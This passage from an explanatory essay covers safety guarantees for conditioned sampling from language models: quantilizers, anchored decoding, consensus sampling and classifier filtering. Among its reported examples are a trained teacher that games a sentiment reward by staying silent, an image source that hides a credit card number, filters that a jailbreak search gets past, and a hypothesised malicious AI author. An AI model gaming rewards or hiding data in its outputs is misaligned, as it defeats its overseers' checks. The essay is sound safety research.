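Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each topic. They found that the resulting distributions resembled those of human participants, though for some topics they could only compare the plots by eye. They also tested whether the recovered prior predicted GPT-4's other judgements about causes and effects, and it did only a little better than a uniform prior. When one thing causes another, its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's judgements, compared with 0.85 for the uniform prior. When one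 thing prevents another, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the recovered prior's typical error was slightly larger.

The method works only if GPT-4 draws its answers from a consistent posterior and assumes, as step 2 does, that the man is equally likely to be met at any age. Even if both conditions hold, the result is GPT-4's distribution, which may not match the real one. For example, Zhu and Griffiths also elicited GPT-4's distribution for the date of superhuman AI, and the chain can recover that distribution even if it is a poor forecast.

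### Coherent but false

The main objection to using coherence to produce labels is the same gap between a model's assumptions and the truth. A set of answers can be consistent and still be wrong. If a model has absorbed a common misconception, its other answers may support the mistake, and redrawing them one by one will then preserve it. Labels can also be coherent because they follow the wrong rule. If the model can recognise confidence as easily as correctness, labels based on whether solutions look confident will be as predictable as labels based on whether they are correct.

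Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical defence of using coherence in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under the model, and study a learner that fits some correct labels while favouring coherent answers. They prove that the prior closest to the true distribution of answers gives the best worst-case guarantee on accuracy, and argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior available. This explains why coherence can help, but the result depends on how accurate the model already is. Their error bound gets tighter with more correct labels but guarantees nothing without any, and for that case they offer only a conjecture.

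Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested the objection by adding misleading features to the data. In one experiment, the model had to choose the correct one of two solutions, and a character in the prompt agreed with one of them, picked at random. Accuracy fell most for the most noticeable features. In another experiment, political statements had separate labels for truth and for political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by leaning even when the prompt was about truth.

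Training data that consisted almost entirely of correct or harmless examples also caused trouble, as did a mixture of mathematics problems and value judgements with no correct answer. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. The tests did not include ICM or Large Language Gibbs, but they included a related method that needs less computation and repeatedly relabels examples using the model's own earlier labels. Shrivastava and colleagues had found this method's labels about as accurate as ICM's on ordinary data.

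Gibbs sampling might work better for questions that have no answer, because a label that changes from draw to draw is a sign of uncertainty. Choi and colleagues report only the majority vote, so their results do not show whether this signal is reliable. This signal would not reveal a confident misconception, which would get the same label in nearly every draw.

Canavan and colleagues also tried adding correctly labelled easy examples and combining several predictors. Both helped in some cases, but neither did so reliably. A developer who wants to use coherent labels therefore still needs to check which rule they follow, using some hard questions with independently verified answers, including ones on which popular belief is wrong.

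## What does a correct sample guarantee?

An exact sample from the posterior can still be harmful, because some harmful texts may meet the constraint. But conditioning can raise the probability of harm only by a limited factor, which depends on how often the unmodified model meets the constraint.

Let q be the probability that a text from the model meets a hard constraint, and let H be any set of harmful texts. By the definition of conditional probability,

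P(H | constraint met) = P(H and constraint met) / q ≤ P(H) / q

If the model writes a harmful text once in a million draws and q is 0.01, the posterior probability of harm is at most one in ten thousand. It reaches that limit only if every harmful text meets the constraint.

Rejection sampling shows why the bound holds. With q = 0.01, the sampler draws an average of 100 texts before one passes. The average number of harmful texts among those drawn is 0.0001, and the output is one of the texts drawn, so the probability that it is harmful is at most 0.0001.

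For a soft constraint that never exceeds 1, Z replaces q. For the four replies to the Sunday invitation, Z is 0.48, so no reply can become more than 2.08 times as probable as before. "Sorry, but thank you." reaches this limit, rising from 0.10 to 0.21.

The bound gets weaker as the constraint gets harder to meet. For the SQLite files, q was about 0.004, so conditioning on validity could make a harmful file up to 250 times as likely. If only one in ten million of the model's texts has the required property, the bound gives no guarantee even when the prior risk is one in a million.

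### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, a proposal for safer AI agents, relies on the same bound. It takes a base distribution over actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks the actions by a score. It then samples from the top share q in proportion to the base probabilities. The resulting distribution is the posterior for the hard constraint "the score is in the top q".

According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement by Taylor's then employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times that of the base distribution when q is 0.1, and at most 100 times when q is 0.01. An agent that maximises the score has no such limit, since it may always choose an action that people almost never take. Best-of-n has a similar limit, with n in place of 1/q.

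*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out when the bound protects the user. Suppose the score leaves out something the designer cares about, and the omission can only make actions worse than they look. If the average loss from the omission is k under the base distribution, it is at most k/q under the quantilizer.

The guarantee fails if the omission can also make actions much better than they look. For example, half of people's actions might have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. These average to zero, so the base distribution seems harmless, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might choose only from the harmful half. In such cases, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

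Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games with deliberately flawed scores. They did better than agents trained to maximise the score in all three. In the game with a simulated hopping robot, the strictest quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the only game where the guarantee applied. The guarantee covers the exact distribution, but the programs learned from a limited set of recorded games and only approximated a quantilizer.

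### Staying close to a safe model

Another kind of guarantee compares the output with that of a second model that the developer considers safe. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of this kind, also called anchored decoding, to prevent language models from copying protected books. The safe model was trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The risky model is more capable, but its training data may have included the books.

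At each step, the program picks the next-token distribution that is closest to the risky model's while keeping its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the safe model's within a budget. When the two models' distributions are similar, the step uses little of the budget and leaves more for later steps. If the prompt looks like a passage the risky model has memorised, the budget starts below zero, and the program follows the safe model until the budget is no longer negative.

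In one test, the risky model was Llama 3.1 70B and the safe one had 1.8 billion parameters. At a setting that removed at least three-quarters of the difference in copying between the two, 53 per cent of the claims in the output passed a fact-check, compared with 9 per cent for the safe model. Generation took about 1.1 times as long as with the risky model alone.

The formal guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest, because Kullback-Leibler divergence is an average. Suppose the safe model gives a harmful token a probability of one in a billion. A divergence of 0.1 at that step, the smallest average budget per token in the experiments, allows the token a probability of about 0.7 per cent. Capping the rise in every token's log-probability at 0.1 would limit it to 1.1 in a billion.

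*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), which introduced this kind of guarantee, handles the problem by adding a second term. If the average divergence is k bits, the probability of any event E is at most

2^((1+ε)k) · P_safe(E) + δ

where δ is the probability that the model writes a text whose log-probability ratio differs from the average by more than a fraction ε. For rare harms, δ can easily be the larger term.

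He and colleagues also tested a version that limits the largest ratio instead of the average. It offered a better trade-off between copying and fluency but a worse one for factual accuracy. The budget also adds up over a text, and in the experiments it totaled between 20 and 4,000 for 200 tokens. Even a worst-case limit of 20 would let a text become e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as probable as under the safe model. This may be acceptable for a long copied passage, which the safe model would almost never write by chance, but not for a harm that takes only a few words.

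Closeness to a safe model doesn't settle the legal question either. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet this kind of guarantee and still enable users to copy a work verbatim. The model that He and colleagues call safe is also safe only with respect to copyright. To prevent insults or dangerous instructions, a developer would need a safe model that rarely produces them.

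### When the safe model is an imitation

The reference model is often a language model trained to imitate people, and it may be more likely than people are to take a bad action. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this gap is hard to avoid. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out simple behaviours that it has never seen people reject. A system that maximises reward can seek out these behaviours without moving far from the imitator.

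The experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that had not been trained to follow instructions. The model played a student, and a second system based on it learned to play the teacher. The teacher's reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. With a total divergence budget of 20 per conversation, the teacher learned to output nothing. The student then usually output nothing too, which counted as neutral and was a safe way to earn reward. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations in 89 per cent of comparisons.

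Even with a divergence budget of 10, the trained teacher was silent on many turns. By the first bound, conditioning on an event with probability e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000, produces a divergence of 10. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that teachers behave this way in even one of 22,000 real conversations. The trained teacher was therefore probably further from real people than from the model that imitates them.

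One proposal is a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the person would give it. If the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to take an action, so a limit on how far a system diverges from the imitator also limits how far it diverges from the person. The imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the system asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at a practical scale.

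### Requiring several models to agree

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) also relies on low probabilities, but takes them from several existing models. The user assumes that at least s of the models are safe without knowing which. *Consensus sampling* works as follows.

1. Pick a model at random and draw a text from it.
2. Compute the probability of this text under every model.
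3. Return the text with probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all of them.
4. Otherwise start again, and return no answer after R failed rounds.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If the models give a text probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the program returns that text with probability 0.025/0.03, or about 83 per cent, each time it is drawn. If one model gives a text a probability of 0.3 and the other two each give it one in a trillion, the program returns it about once in every 100 billion times it is drawn.

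In each round, the program returns any given text with probability equal to the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to it, because the average over all the models cancels. This is at most the text's average probability under the safe models. Summing over all harmful texts and R rounds gives a total risk of at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. With R = 10 and safe models that cause harm once in a million answers, the risk is at most one in 100,000, even if the third model always gives harmful answers.

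Like the first bound, this one holds for any set of harmful texts, including those no inspector could recognise as harmful. Kalai and colleagues tested it on ordinary-looking images with a hidden credit card number. One of three image sources always hid a number, so choosing a source at random would leak it a third of the time. Consensus sampling leaked nothing on 30 prompts. It returned no image for 37 per cent of them when R was 1, and always returned one when R was 4. The test was easy because the two safe sources were the same model and so had identical output distributions.

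Even when all the language models are safe, they may give very different probabilities to the same long text, and the program then rarely answers. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that sometimes returns one of the rejected texts instead of giving no answer. Since Kalai and colleagues prove that no method can improve on their trade-off between worst-case risk and unanswered prompts, the extra answers must raise the worst-case risk. Consensus sampling is most practical for short or tightly specified answers, such as a decision between two options or a chemical formula.

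### When the classifier is wrong

Most of the samplers in the earlier sections have no second model to stay close to. They condition on a classifier's verdict, so their safety depends on the classifier's errors. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's texts are bad, and the classifier passes 5 per cent of bad texts and 95 per cent of good ones. The share of bad texts among those that pass is

(0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.95) = 0.0005 / 0.941

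or about 0.05 per cent. The filter divides the odds of a bad text by 19, the ratio of the two pass rates. The bound from the start of this section would give only 0.01/0.941, or 1.06 per cent, because it assumes nothing about the classifier's accuracy.

The same classifier gives very different results on other prompts.

| Bad texts before filtering | Bad texts among those that pass |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% |
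| 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 99% | 84% |
| 100% | 100% |

In the last row, the jailbreak always works, so every draft is bad. Rejection sampling then discards about 19 drafts and returns the twentieth, so in effect it searches for a bad text that the classifier passes. Limiting the number of drafts reduces this risk. With at most three, the chance that any of them passes is about 14 per cent, and if none does, the program can decline to answer.

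The table also assumes that the classifier still passes only 5 per cent of bad texts. That figure is an average over the bad texts in its test set, and new kinds of bad text may pass much more often.

The figures also no longer hold if a program searches for the highest score instead of drawing at random from the texts that pass. If the classifier gives its highest scores to some of the bad texts it wrongly passes, the search may return a bad text nearly every time, as best-of-n does when it over-optimises a reward model.

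### When the chain has not converged

All these calculations assume exact samples. If the total variation distance between a chain's output and its target is ε, the probability of an event can differ between the two by up to ε. Suppose the target's risk of producing a harmful text is at most one in ten thousand. A distance of 0.01 would be excellent for most purposes, but the entire error could fall on harmful texts, so the chain's risk could be as high as 1.01 per cent, about 100 times the bound.

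To keep the guarantee roughly intact, ε would have to be about one in 100,000. If the distance halves every 100 steps, going from 0.01 to 0.00001 takes only about 1,000 more steps. But a user would have to know the rate of convergence to choose the number of steps, and this is rarely possible for real language models.

If a chain's starting text and all its proposals are fresh samples from the unmodified model, its risk is bounded even before it converges. The output after n drafts, including the starting text, is always one of those drafts, so the risk is at most n times the model's own. If the model's risk is one in a million, the bound for 100 drafts is again one in ten thousand.

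The argument fails for suffix resampling. Once the chain accepts an unusual beginning, every later draft may keep it, and harmful endings may be much more common after that beginning than in the model's ordinary output. A user who needs a strict limit on rare harms therefore has good reason to prefer rejection sampling, or a chain that always restarts from the beginning, if the model satisfies the constraint often enough to make these methods practical.

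### What the model infers from unlikely evidence

Conditioning also changes what a text implies about its origin. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of the data people collect from the world. To predict what comes next, the model has to infer what situation could have produced the text so far. Suppose the text says that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. If the model has little information about him, it may infer that he wanted to be near his family. If it has information that he grew up there, it may instead infer that there has been an earthquake.

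The worry is that unlikely evidence may have an unwanted explanation. Suppose a user conditions on a research paper of extraordinary quality. The model expects one document in 1,000 to come from an advanced AI, which writes papers this good 1 per cent of the time, while people do so once in a million documents. The odds are then

(0.001 × 0.01) : (0.999 × 0.000001)

or about 10 to 1 that an AI wrote the paper. If the model thinks that one in ten such AIs is malicious, the probability of a malicious author rises from one in 10,000 to about 9 per cent. The user wanted better research but got a prediction of what an AI would write, possibly one with harmful aims.

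A better sampler does not help, because this is the correct posterior. The first bound doesn't help either, because dividing one in 10,000 by the probability of the evidence, about 0.000011, gives about 9, and a probability can never be above 1 anyway.

Hubinger and colleagues still consider conditioning the safest known way to get human-level or slightly better work out of such models. Their main answer is to choose the evidence more carefully, so that the model predicts people and not other AIs. In the example, the user could add that the paper dates from 2015, which would make an AI author far less likely. But the date is only part of the text, and the model may infer that it is false. Hubinger and colleagues call such a condition an *observation conditional*, because the user can specify what a camera or a web page shows but can't directly specify what is true. Likewise, conditioning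 on a classifier's verdict of "harmless" is different from conditioning on harmlessness.

Another answer is to ask for less extraordinary results. If people produce work of the requested quality once in 100 documents and the AI always does, the odds in the example become about 10 to 1 in favour of a human author. This resembles choosing a larger q for a quantilizer, which also trades some quality for a lower risk.

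The argument may also not apply to current systems. Hubinger and colleagues note that a language model might instead be, for example, a loose collection of heuristics, which might make no such inference about the author. They are also unsure whether models fine-tuned on human feedback are still predictors in this sense. Their concern is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. One way to test it, for example, is to check whether asking a model for better work makes it write more like an AI.

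### Agents and repeated use

A Markov chain can revise a draft many times because nobody has acted on it yet. An agent that uses tools acts before its text is complete. If its third step sends an email and its tenth shows that this was a mistake, the sampler can't unsend the email by rewriting the third step in the transcript.

The sampler could instead choose each action separately, but the bound then applies to each step separately and compounds over the series. Suppose each choice conditions on an event with probability one half. Any single action can become at most twice as probable, but a series of 20 actions can become 2²⁰, or about a million, times as probable. Conditioning once on a property of the whole series, also with probability one half, would limit the increase to a factor of two. But the agent would then have to check the series before carrying out any of it. That requires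 simulating how the world will respond, and the guarantee would be only as good as the simulation.

MIRI reports a related weakness, that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the silent teacher used most of its divergence budget early and could then stay silent while adding little divergence. When they made the conversations longer without raising the total budget, the share of silent turns stayed about the same or went up. They conclude that developers should limit the total divergence, not the average per token.

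Risk also accumulates across independent outputs. If each has a one in ten thousand chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful output among 10,000 is 63 per cent. To keep the total risk over a million outputs below 1 per cent, a developer must limit the risk per output to about one in 100 million. If the constraint has q = 0.01 and the developer relies on the first bound alone, the unmodified model must cause harm in no more than about one in 10 billion texts.

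Kalai and colleagues note the same limit for consensus sampling. They prove that one answer leaks at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a secret, which is 2.3 bits when R is 4. The credit card numbers in their test had 67 bits, so after 29 answers the bound would no longer rule out a complete leak. Outputs that are each harmless, such as parts of a program, can also do damage when someone combines them. A constraint that scores one text at a time can't detect this, and Kalai and colleagues leave the extension to agents as an open question.

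For now, an agent could use a sampler to revise its plan and stop for a person's approval before any step it can't undo. This would limit the harm from a bad sample, but the person would have to judge each of these steps before seeing its results.
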